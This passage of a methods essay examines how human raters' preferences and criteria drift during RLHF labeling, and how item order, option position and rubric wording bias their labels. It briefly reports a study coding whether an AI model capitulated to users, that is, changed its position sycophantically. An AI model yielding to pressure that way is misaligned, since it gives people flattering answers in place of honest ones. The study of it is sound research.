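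The results are more worrying for ratings than for comparisons. In another experiment with the noises, the arbitrary number changed the price people asked but not where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream. A rater's first few scores out of 10 may therefore set an arbitrary level for the rest, while choices between two answers stay much the same. But comparisons may be unreliable too. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. A rater may be equally unsure, at first, whether a chatbot's joke in a medical answer is a merit or a fault.

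### Why consistency cannot decide between the theories

Both theories predict that an experienced rater will be consistent. Under Plott's, the rater has found a stable preference, and under the other, the rater remembers earlier choices and sticks to them. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered every choice and wanted to avoid contradictions would never make intransitive choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A), however arbitrary the first choice had been. *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)* therefore distinguishes consistent values that people discover from those that earlier prices have shaped. This is a problem for Ghafouri and colleagues, who propose consistency across equivalent questions as the main test of whether a label reflects a genuine preference. The test can provide good evidence that a rater lacks a stable preference,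 but only weaker evidence that a preference existed before labeling began.

A better test is to give people different starting points and check whether their preferences converge. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, compared the two theories this way in surveys about what people would pay for a good. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Preference learning versus coherent arbitrariness*, the results favored preferences that converge through repetition and learning over values that stay tied to an arbitrary starting point. This conflicts with the noise experiments, in which the groups stayed apart. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to something and hold more stable ones later. This position leaves open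 whether the stable preferences depend on where the person started.

A developer can run the same test by randomly assigning new raters to different opening batches, one in which the long answers are mostly good and one in which they are mostly padded. If both groups judge a common set of pairs alike after 200 comparisons, the opening batch no longer affects their judgments. The raters should not discuss their work during the test, because raters who share a chat room could agree with one another on an arbitrary standard. When Ariely and colleagues had students bid against each other in small markets, bids converged within each market but not across markets that had started from different numbers.

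Convergence would still not prove that the raters had discovered what they wanted. Tiredness could push both groups toward short answers.

### What the developer wants raters for

Whether a change of view is an improvement also depends on the rater's role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles, which developers often mix without noticing.

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how well the applicants' labels agreed with their own. If a rater's view changes, the later labels are better when they are closer to what the designers would have said, and worse otherwise. The rater's reasons don't matter,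 and the designers may overrule any label.

Under the evidence model, developers use labels to learn either a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. For facts, a change in a rater's view is welcome if it makes the rater more accurate. For community opinion, whether a change is welcome depends on why the developer chose the rater. A rater hired to predict what others think can improve with practice, but one included as a member of a representative sample becomes less useful if labeling has given them tastes that the rest of the population doesn't share.

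Under the authority model, raters have a say because they represent the public, and their decision binds the developer even if it disagrees. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Legislators can change their minds, so a developer who has granted this authority can't discard later votes as drift or keep only the votes it likes. But a representative group that has spent weeks reading chatbot answers may no longer think like the public it was drawn from. The example of juries partly answers this objection, because jurors are supposed to hear evidence that other citizens haven't heard. That answer works only if the raters changed their minds because they learned something relevant, rather than because they were bored.

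Coyne recommends choosing a model for each quality being judged: extension for style, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for politically contested behavior. This costs more than collecting a single set of labels, and developers must still decide how much each quality counts. But it spares raters from having to guess whose idea of helpfulness to use, a common problem when they are told only to pick the more "helpful" answer.

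### A rater who goes off long answers

A rater might prefer long, confident answers at first but short ones after 200 comparisons. The rater may have noticed errors that the confident tone had hidden, grown tired of reading, or become irritated by a style that wouldn't bother most users, who see it only occasionally.

If the rater's job is to extend the designers' judgment, the designers should label some of the same pairs themselves. If they want thorough answers for a research tool, the early labels were right and the rater needs correcting. For a voice assistant, they might want the opposite. The designers who label the pairs shouldn't have just read 200 answers, or their preferences may have drifted in the same way.

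If the labels are evidence, length and accuracy need separate treatment. The developer can test the rater on pairs with known correct answers to see whether they have become better at catching confident mistakes. If they have, the developer should use the late labels for accuracy. Those labels may still be poor evidence of how much length users like, so early labels are the better default for length, because the rater's exposure was then closest to a typical user's. Fresh raters or actual users would be better still. Someone who uses the product all day may be more like the practiced rater, so a developer serving both typical and heavy users needs evidence from both.

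If the rater is exercising authority over how the system behaves, the developer should ask which kind of answer the system should give, given that most people will see such answers only occasionally, instead of asking for the rater's personal reaction. A rater who has learned that long answers hide mistakes can use that knowledge, and one who is merely tired of long answers has a reason to set the tiredness aside. The developer should train on this considered judgment, provided it told raters at the start that it would.

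The late labels are the better choice for accuracy, if the check confirms it, and the early labels are better for capturing what occasional users enjoy. Training a single score on all 200 comparisons would mix the two.

### Choices to write down before collection starts

Developers who wait until the labels are in can pick whichever stage produces the model they already prefer. A short record made in advance prevents this. For each quality that raters judge, it should state:

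- whether raters are extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence or exercising authority, and who may overrule them;
- whose judgment the labels should match, and how often those people see such outputs;
- which labels count, for example those from a rater's first 20 comparisons, those made after passing an accuracy test, or second answers given several days later;
- what would show that a change of view is an improvement, such as higher accuracy on known answers or closer agreement with new users;
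- what happens to the other labels, which developers should keep with their dates and order even if they don't train on them;
- how the company will describe the process in public.

The last item guards against what Coyne calls misattribution. If a company removes the raters who disagreed with its staff and then says the public decided how its model behaves, it has kept control while appearing to share responsibility.

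## Instructing raters while their criteria are still changing

After deciding whose judgment to train on, a developer still has to tell raters what to look for. To write instructions, someone has to know the criteria in advance, but people often find out what they want from an output only after reading several. Judging outputs then changes their standards, an effect called criteria drift. Developers can revise the instructions as raters learn, but the early labels are then out of date. They can also teach raters a fixed rule, which makes labels more consistent but may replace the raters' own views.

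### Criteria that come from grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine industry practitioners a tool called EvalGen, which builds automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model had to pick up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Participants chose criteria, mostly from a list the tool suggested, and marked outputs good or bad while thinking aloud. The tool then kept the checks that best matched their grades.

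The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of those two found rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of drift, each in five of the nine participants. People wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the names were proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns and one common noun would have failed early in the session and passed later, under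 a criterion with the same name.

One of these two participants also said twice that they had graded an output as bad only to match their earlier grades, though they didn't think it was bad. Such grades make a rater look reliable but reflect a standard the rater no longer holds.

The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how often or how much it would change a preference dataset. The participants were volunteers with experience of language models. They had at most 40 minutes, and nearly all worked on the same task. They graded single outputs instead of comparing two. They were also free to set their own criteria, whereas hired raters usually work from someone else's criteria and may feel less entitled to change them.

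### Learning about quality or copying the examples

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. Participants might change them again for a new model with different faults. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, raise another possibility, that people overfit to the data by basing their criteria on features of the few outputs they see.

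In one study, five dietitians, five math teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for three prompts in their field. They wrote one set after reading only the prompt, then added to it or revised it after reading three AI answers. Before seeing any answers, the experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting. Afterward, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. After reading an answer that opened by saying a product was a poor choice for the user, one dietitian added a criterion that answers should give this verdict right away.

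Other additions came from the experts' own knowledge. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a criterion that excluded those diets by name. A rater who does this has noticed a real gap in the instructions.

Everyone saw the same three answers to each prompt, so the results don't show which criteria people would have reached from other examples. Randomly assigning raters to different opening batches, as in the convergence test, would show this if the raters also wrote down their criteria. Until then, it is safer to draw practice items from several models and include many types of failure, because raters who see only samples with bullet points may start to expect them.

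### Structured labeling

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, used the term concept evolution for a similar problem in ordinary data labeling: a person's idea of a category, such as spam, changes as they label examples of it. In a test described in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. They gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average, so each expert changed about 37 labels on average. Random slips should move roughly as many pages into a category as out of it. For six of the nine experts, the changes were significantly lopsided, which suggests that their idea of the category had shifted.

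Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labeling, lets people sort items into named groups within each category. Someone labeling pictures of cats might put lions in one group and cat posters in another. If they later decide that lions don't count, they can relabel every lion at once by moving the group. An assisted version also recommends groups and shows similar items. People who used structured labeling revised more labels, labeled more consistently and preferred it to the traditional method. *Machine Teaching* (2017) points out that labels for such subgroups help the person who is still working out the concept, not the learning algorithm.

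The groups also remind people of their earlier decisions, which could encourage the kind of matching that Shankar and colleagues' participant admitted to, but structured labeling makes those decisions easy to change. In preference labeling, a group might contain all the pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder. A rater who changed their mind about that trade-off could review those pairs together. However, the experiments tested categories rather than preferences, and a comparison between two long answers may belong in several groups, so automatically reversing every preference in a group would be risky.

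### Rubrics that users can revise

Newer systems let people revise rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often with a description of what earns each score. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen's method, in which a person chooses the criteria, with one that chose them automatically. On product descriptions, EvalGen's method caught 73% of bad outputs using four checks, while the automatic method caught 49% using nine. On summaries of medical calls, both methods caught 33%.

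*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that grades the user's rubric against a second rubric, which checks that the criteria fit the task, the score levels are distinct and the wording is descriptive. In one experiment, 36 people designed rubrics with this tool or one of two simpler ones. The rubrics made with iRULER improved most, and its users found it the most helpful. However, a language model scored the rubrics, partly with the same rubric that had guided the users. The researchers checked the model's scores against human experts for essays but not for rubrics. Only six people took part in the study where users could apply a rubric, find problems and go back to fix it.

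*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system that has a language model compare records two at a time, derives criteria and scoring rules from the results, and lets the user edit them. In an early study with 12 practitioners, people discovered criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Another wanted to correct a few cases, but the model rescored everything. Attune therefore lets users store their own scores for selected examples and see how closely its scores match theirs after each revision. It scored records more accurately than ordinary prompting on three tasks, and eight domain experts tried it.

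The stored examples are a useful safeguard, but they go out of date if the user's standards change. All three systems also serve people who set the criteria themselves. They make it easier to turn a changing view into consistent automatic scores, which is different from getting better preference labels from hired raters.

### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues influence how people choose, so that the choices fit the preference model a developer plans to use. In their experiments, people first learned a game's scoring, in which, for instance, each move subtracted a point and reaching the goal added 50. They then compared short paths that a vehicle took across the game's grid.

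The researchers tried to move people toward two preference models. Under the "partial return" model, people prefer the path that earns more points within the clip. Under the "regret" model, they prefer the path whose decisions are closer to the best possible ones. If one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal, and another heads straight for the goal but hasn't reached it when the clip ends, people would prefer the first path under the partial return model and the second under the regret model.

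Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, which path reflected better decision-making. They also tested whether the teaching carried over to a second game. In the table, "yes" means that choices fit the target model significantly better than the control group's did:

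| Intervention | People per group | Moved toward partial return | Moved toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The researchers suspect that the regret training failed to carry over because it tired people out. Participants in that group reported more trouble focusing and following the rule. People without training were already close to the regret model, which also left less room for improvement.

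In a follow-up where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the question was reworded to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it earned. The new wording didn't significantly move choices toward the model that combines the two, but it did move them significantly toward the regret model. Developers should therefore test the effect of a reworded question before using it throughout a campaign.

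When people's choices fit a preference model more closely, the reward function learned from those choices was usually better, but not always. People who learned to calculate partial return and judged paths in the same game made choices that fit the partial-return model much better than the control group's did, yet the reward function learned from their choices performed worse. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial-return choices can reveal about the underlying rewards.

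Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could measure performance because they had set the true rewards themselves. Nobody has a comparable standard for whether a chatbot should joke about a diagnosis. They also note that the differences between these preference models mostly disappear when people judge single replies, as raters do in most RLHF for language models. The lessons about regret and partial return therefore matter less for text than the finding that a short training session or a new question can change which option people pick.

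### When consistency comes from teaching the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people turn their underlying values into choices, not the values themselves. That is plausible in a game whose point values everyone has just learned, but less so when raters form their preferences while they label. If a rater has no settled view about humor in medical answers, an instruction to pick the more professional answer gives them one. Their labels will then be consistent, but will mostly show that they followed the instruction.

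Clarifying a rubric can make raters agree more with one another without making their ratings more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) identified the clauses of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed, and clarified them. On a set of text summaries, this increased agreement among the judges more than similar edits to random clauses did, but it didn't make them agree more with human experts. On two other datasets, targeting the disputed clauses had no detectable benefit. These judges were models, but human raters can also learn to share an interpretation of a rule that the people they represent would reject.

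*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) used human coders to classify why an AI model had changed its position in a conversation. In a pilot, their agreement fell below the target of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then tightened the rubric, partly by telling coders to choose "capitulation" whenever the reason was unclear. Agreement rose to 0.74 for one model and 0.72 for another. Some of that gain probably came from putting every unclear case in one category, which also biases the results toward capitulation. Before the pilot, the researchers had committed to tightening the rubric, and they published the original coding so readers can compare the two.

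Teaching raters which answer to prefer works when their job is to apply the designers' judgment, but it defeats the purpose when the labels are meant to show what users like. Much training influences raters without giving them the answer. For example, raters told to check factual claims before considering tone still choose the winner themselves, but the instruction draws their attention to accuracy and will probably lead them to give it more weight. A developer can measure this effect by having some raters from the target population judge the same pairs without the training. If the trained raters agree more with one another but less with this group, the training has moved them away from the people they are supposed to represent.

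### Four ways to handle changing criteria

Developers can have raters practice on comparisons that they then discard, ask for a separate grade on each criterion, number each version of the guidelines, or have raters regrade early items:

| Procedure | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded practice phase | Labels paid for but not used, or 10% of the total if raters practice on 20 of 200 comparisons | Labels made just after practice still differ systematically from later ones on similar pairs |
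| Grading by criterion | Several judgments per output instead of one | A fault in one respect lowers the scores for unrelated criteria |
| Versioned guidelines | Staff time for writing, and relabeling after each change | New versions keep adding exceptions, or raters agree more with one another but not with the people they stand in for |
| Regrading early items | A second judgment for each item | A third round changes as many labels as the second did |

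A practice phase is the simplest option, but its proper length is unknown. One participant in the EvalGen study suggested 20 examples, which would be half the work of a rater who makes only 40 comparisons. Correcting raters' answers during practice helps them apply the designers' standards, while practice without correction gives their own criteria a chance to form.

Grading each criterion separately gives raters less to keep in mind. Three of Shankar and colleagues' participants found it hard to remember every criterion while giving a single grade. But raters who score criteria separately may still not judge them separately. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who merged several criteria into a few general impressions and relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references. Since good answers are often good in several respects, correlated scores alone don't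 prove that raters merged the criteria. A better check is to make one date in an answer wrong and see whether the answer's tone score also falls.

Raters can also interpret the same criterion differently. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators without specialist knowledge applied criteria written with community input. Their agreement varied widely between objects and was especially low for images of a guide cane, a mobility aid for blind people. The annotators lacked context that the rubric's designers had taken for granted.

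Guidelines can supply some of this context, but Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) say in *Revolt* that comprehensive ones are often prohibitively hard to write, even for concepts that seem simple. They add that screening out poor workers doesn't fix inconsistencies caused by unclear instructions. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, recommend definitions that settle many real boundary cases. In the EvalGen study, for example, participants all had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. One worked example would have shown which reading was correct.

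If the guidelines are numbered and each label is stored with the version it was made under, a team can see which labels a later change might affect. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, tested how much work this can save. If a bank lowers its threshold for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000, only payments between those amounts need new labels. Across several such tasks, the method reprocessed 14.7% of old records, which included 94.6% of the records the change affected. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 for relabeling and retraining on everything. The tasks mostly used rules that software could apply. If a new guideline tells raters to prefer short answers unless the question is complicated, someone still has to decide which old questions were complicated.

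Regrading makes sense if criteria eventually settle, as when teachers revise a grading scheme partway through a pile of essays and go back to the first ones. Criteria may not settle in open-ended work. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that scientists' standards for research ideas changed between two waves of rating, but whether such standards stabilize, fluctuate or keep changing is unknown. A developer should therefore first regrade a random sample of early items, and regrade the other early items only if many labels change.

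When raters regrade old items, the interface should hide their earlier labels and mix the old items with new ones so that raters don't recognize a regrading round. If the guidelines have changed, the developer should also have some raters regrade under the old version. Otherwise it can't tell whether the labels changed because the raters' views did or because the guidelines did.

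## Ordering the items and the options

Even raters who agree on the criteria may judge an answer differently after a bad one than after a good one, or favor whichever answer they read first. Developers control the order of both the items and the options within each item. Randomizing these orders takes little effort, but the common methods remove different errors.

### How one item can change the next judgment

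A contrast effect moves a judgment away from the previous item, so an ordinary response looks worse after an excellent one, while assimilation moves it toward the previous item and makes the same response look better. Anchoring can produce assimilation when a rater starts from the last score they gave and adjusts too little. Under the gambler's fallacy, a rater who expects half their labels to be "yes" grows reluctant to give that label again after three in a row, even though the items come in random order. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) cites evidence of this fallacy among loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires.

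Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both make successive judgments differ more than the items do, while assimilation and anchoring make them more alike. Mathur and colleagues looked for both patterns in existing datasets with a regression:

current label = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × reference label + noise

The reference label, usually an expert's, accounts for what the current item deserves. If raters judged each item on its own, β1 would be zero.

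β1 was negative in two tasks with binary answers. In the first, crowd workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. In the second, they judged which of two events happened earlier. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, β1 was −0.17 in the first task and −0.57 in the second. These are logistic coefficients, so a worker who would say "yes" 50% of the time after a "no" would say it about 46% of the time after a "yes" in the first task, and about 36% in the second. Neither coefficient was significant when the analysis included all workers, possibly because some gave every item the same label.

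In a third task, workers used a slider to score how well machine translations preserved the original meaning. For good workers, β1 was 0.030, meaning that a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations. Their β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last, which the researchers attribute to workers getting used to the scale. For workers who had failed the quality checks, β1 was 0.192 and did not fall.

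The translation figures could be too low or too high. The reference label was an average from workers who had seen the items in the same order, so it probably included part of the effect, which would lower the figures. But a worker who is lenient for ten minutes gives several high scores in a row even if no item influences the next, which would raise them.

Even a small order effect can remain after averaging if all the workers see the items in the same order, as they did here. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than translations that followed a bad one. With 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. Some of that gap may reflect chance differences between the two sets of translations, though it was highly significant. Mathur and colleagues expected little harm to rankings of whole translation systems, since each system's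 outputs followed good and bad ones about equally often. They were more worried about training automatic metrics on the individual scores, which is close to what developers do when they train a reward model.

### Trends over a batch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied how raters' judgments drift over a batch rather than how the previous item affects them. They had 908 raters judge whether tweets were hateful or offensive, in batches of 50 drawn from 3,000 tweets. Raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

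The evidence for this trend is weaker than the 44,550 labels suggest. The tweets in each batch were in random order, but all 15 raters of a batch saw the same order. With 60 batches, only 60 different tweets appeared in each position. If the later tweets happened to be milder, the rates would fall even if no rater labeled differently over time. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomization could explain the slope.

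Their standard errors are also about what 44,550 independent labels would give, but labels of the same tweet tend to agree. If two labels of one tweet correlate at 0.3, the true standard errors are larger by a factor of √(1 + 14 × 0.3), or about 2.3. The decline in "offensive" labels would still be significant at the 5% level, but the decline in "hateful" labels would not. Showing each rater the tweets in a different order would have mostly removed this doubt, because every tweet would have appeared early for some raters and late for others.

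The layout of the questions affected the labels more than a tweet's place in the batch did. The labels come from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which used five versions of the task. Raters called 26.8% of tweets hateful when the questions about hate and offensiveness appeared on one screen, and 33.5% when they answered the hate question for all 50 tweets before starting on offensiveness. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which the rate was 46.6% when the hate question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Similar effects could occur when raters score accuracy, tone and overall quality, so developers should test the order of those questions too.

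Drift doesn't always go in the same direction or build up within a session. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked passages as annoying or not. After the first fifth of the items, one annotator marked passages as annoying at a steady rate. The other's rate was steady within each of two batches labeled on different days, but rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between the batches on one group of papers.

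### Opening items and runs of similar items

Toker, Sarne and Schler directly tested how the first few items affect scores in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*. Across 17 experiments, 1,640 people rated the sentiment of customer reviews from 1 to 5. People who started with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who started with very negative ones gave higher scores. This is a contrast effect in Mathur and colleagues' terms, because the scores moved away from the opening reviews, though Toker and colleagues call it anchoring.

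Without calibration reviews, errors were 19% larger on the first five reviews than on the last five. Toker and colleagues then added three calibration reviews at the start and discarded the scores given to them. The average error was 0.58 points without calibration, 0.54 with three random reviews and 0.47 with three chosen ones. Their rules were to prefer reviews on which people agree, avoid starting with an extreme review, and put a very negative one second and a middling one third. The same rules reduced error on hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16.

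This is easy to add to the practice phase, but "error" here meant distance from other people's average score. That is a sensible standard for judging what a reviewer felt. If the developer wants to learn a rater's own taste, however, the rater isn't wrong for being far from the average, and calibration items could pull their ratings toward it.

Other evidence of contrast is less direct. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that raters judged tweets less hateful when they came after a more hateful tweet. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored texts from fully objective to fully subjective, and one said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as less subjective. That is one person's recollection, but it describes a plausible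 way for contrast to arise.

The translation scores moved toward the previous item, and the review and tweet judgments moved away from it. A developer therefore can't assume a direction and subtract a standard correction.

### Sequence effects in comparisons of AI outputs

The closest test on AI outputs uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. People who had just seen strong models did not reject both answers more often, as we would expect them to if contrast worked from one comparison to the next.

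This is good evidence against a large contrast effect on the site, but it applies only partly to paid labeling. The test used the general strength of the previous two models rather than the quality of the answers the voter had read. Voters also wrote their own prompts and could leave at any time, whereas a paid rater may judge 200 pairs in a row.

The votes did change over longer periods. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Voters' standard for an acceptable answer rose while their preference between answers held steady, which is a reason to prefer comparisons to scores in a long labeling campaign. A flat overall share could still hide changes that cancel out, such as voters caring more about accuracy and less about length.

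Nobody appears to have published Mathur and colleagues' regression for paid raters comparing AI outputs. A developer that stores the order of its labels could easily run it. It could test, for example, whether a rater who has just picked the longer answer is more likely to pick the longer one in the next pair, after accounting for how often that rater picks longer answers overall and what other raters chose for that pair.

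### Left and right, first and second

The largest position effects come from choices between identical options. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had 142 people taste two to five wines one at a time and name their favorite. Each person's samples were actually all the same wine. Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70% preferred the first. With four or five samples, people who knew more about wine also tended to favor the last one. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that these tasters kept comparing each new wine with their current favorite, which gave later wines more chances to win.

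Raters can reread both answers, and one answer is usually better, so the effect should be smaller in labeling. The available figures agree:

| Data | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Compar:IA, a French public arena | Model A won 49.94% of about 137,000 decisive votes | The released data are balanced by construction |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, paid raters | Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5% | Stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses |
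| PARIKSHA, evaluations in several languages | Over 90% of human verdicts stayed the same when the options were swapped | Ordinary slips also change verdicts |

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) report the French result in *What Wins a Vote?* and call the position effect negligible. With so many votes, even a half-point departure from 50% would have been detectable. But if the balancing reassigned the labels A and B after the vote, the figure would not show which side of the screen voters favored.

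In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters usually judged each pair of responses. The second response won 53% of the tasks that had an overall winner. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, where the second response led by 18.5% to 14.8%. That fits a position effect, which should matter most when the responses are close in quality. But when raters scored the two responses separately, the second also received the higher helpfulness score more often, by 39.3% to 33.9%, so it may simply have been better. The paper mentions both explanations. Showing some pairs in reverse order would have helped distinguish between them.

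*PARIKSHA* (2024) reversed the order of a random 10% of its pairs. Position and ordinary inconsistency together changed fewer than one in ten verdicts on average.

An average near 50% can also hide raters who lean in opposite directions. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a design that would reveal this. Researchers show 15 pairs in both orders and calculate bias separately for each annotator.

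The direction of the order effect may depend on when people make up their minds. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths note in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that people sometimes favor early evidence and sometimes late evidence, and that recent work links this to whether they update their views as they go or only at the end. An interface that reveals the second answer only after the rater has finished the first could therefore have a different effect from one that shows both at once.

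### Comparing the designs

Developers can show all raters the items in the same random order or give each rater a different random order. Separately, they can swap the sides on which the two answers appear and decide whether to group items by topic.

| Design | Effect of the previous item | Trend over the session | Left-right effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order for all raters | Stays in each item's average | Shifts early and late items differently | Remains |
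| A separate random order for each rater | Becomes noise that averages out | Shifts all items equally on average | Remains |
| Sides swapped for half the showings | Remains | Remains | Mostly cancels |
| Items grouped by topic | Comes mostly from the same topic | Gets mixed up with topic if all raters see the groups in one order | Remains |

Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate order for each rater. Suppose the previous item typically moves a score by 0.05 standard deviations, roughly what the translation data suggest. If 15 raters share an order, their scores all shift the same way, and their average is still off by 0.05. If each has a different order, some scores shift up and others down, and the typical error in the average falls to 0.05/√15, or about 0.013. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) says that shared working conditions can also correlate raters' errors and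 reduce the effective sample size. With a correlation of just 0.1, 15 raters provide about as much information as six independent ones.

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so order effects can't be averaged out within a pair. Random order still helps because the reward model learns from many pairs with similar features. If short answers follow good and bad pairs equally often, the sequence effect won't consistently count for or against short answers.

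Giving each rater a separate random order can't remove a trend that all raters share. If raters become 4.5 percentage points less likely to call a tweet offensive over a batch, and each tweet is equally likely to appear anywhere in it, every tweet's rate falls by about 2.2 points on average. Comparisons between tweets are still fair, but the overall rate is too low. A shared change in taste is more serious for a reward model, because random order only spreads early and late tastes evenly over the pairs.

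Randomization also covers only the items that exist when the developer creates the order. Outputs from a new version of the model arrive late in the campaign, when raters' preferences may already have changed. If the developer holds back some early pairs for later batches, it can compare old and new outputs under the same conditions.

Swapping sides at random works much like randomizing the order. If half the raters see an answer on the left and half see it on the right, a small position effect almost cancels, but a large one leaves some distortion. With an effect as strong as the one for wine, an answer that 90% of raters would otherwise choose would win about 95% of the time on the favored side and 79% on the other, or 87% overall. If each pair has only one label, the developer should also check that long answers, and answers from each model, appear equally often on both sides. A developer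 who stores the side with each label can later estimate the effect and remove it from the fitted scores.

Grouping items by topic saves effort, since a rater who has just read about one tax rule can judge the next answer about it faster. The evidence on how grouping affects labels is indirect. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compared emotion labels given to utterances in their original context with labels given to the same utterances in random order. The labels differed significantly, and annotators agreed slightly more under random order. The random-order labels may still be less accurate, because the context may have revealed what the speaker felt. If specialist topics need grouping, developers can keep the groups short, vary their order between raters and shuffle the items within each group.

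### When an algorithm chooses the next item

To save money, some developers use active learning, in which an algorithm picks the items whose labels should improve the model most. Beck points out that this conflicts with random ordering. In preference labeling, the algorithm might start with a broad mix and move toward pairs it can't yet predict, making late pairs more closely matched than early ones. If raters also become less consistent over time, the developer can't tell whether the pairs or the raters caused the extra disagreement. Raters may also get long runs of similar pairs. Because early labels determine which items come next, an early bias can affect what the model learns about later.

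Beck recommends weighing the expected bias against the savings. A compromise is to let the algorithm choose several hundred pairs at a time, then shuffle them separately for each rater. The algorithm would respond more slowly to new labels, so the saving would be smaller. How much smaller depends on the task, and a developer can estimate it by replaying the selection on old labels with different batch sizes. Adding a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs to every batch, perhaps 10%, would also give the developer a set whose difficulty doesn't depend on the algorithm.

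## Setting the length of sessions and campaigns

Giving each rater a separate random order spreads a trend evenly over the items, but raters still change as they work. Developers can limit the change by setting how many comparisons each rater makes in one sitting and over the whole campaign. Three processes grow with that number. Familiarity changes how much raters like a kind of answer they have seen many times. Practice makes them better at the task. Fatigue, which here includes boredom, makes them read less or take less care.

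A break or a change of material can help distinguish fatigue, learning and familiarity. A night's rest should reverse fatigue but leave most of what a rater has learned. Switching to outputs from a model with a different style should undo some familiarity but not fatigue. If a rater's preference for short answers fades every morning and returns every afternoon, tiredness is a more likely cause than a new view about length.

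### Familiarity with a style

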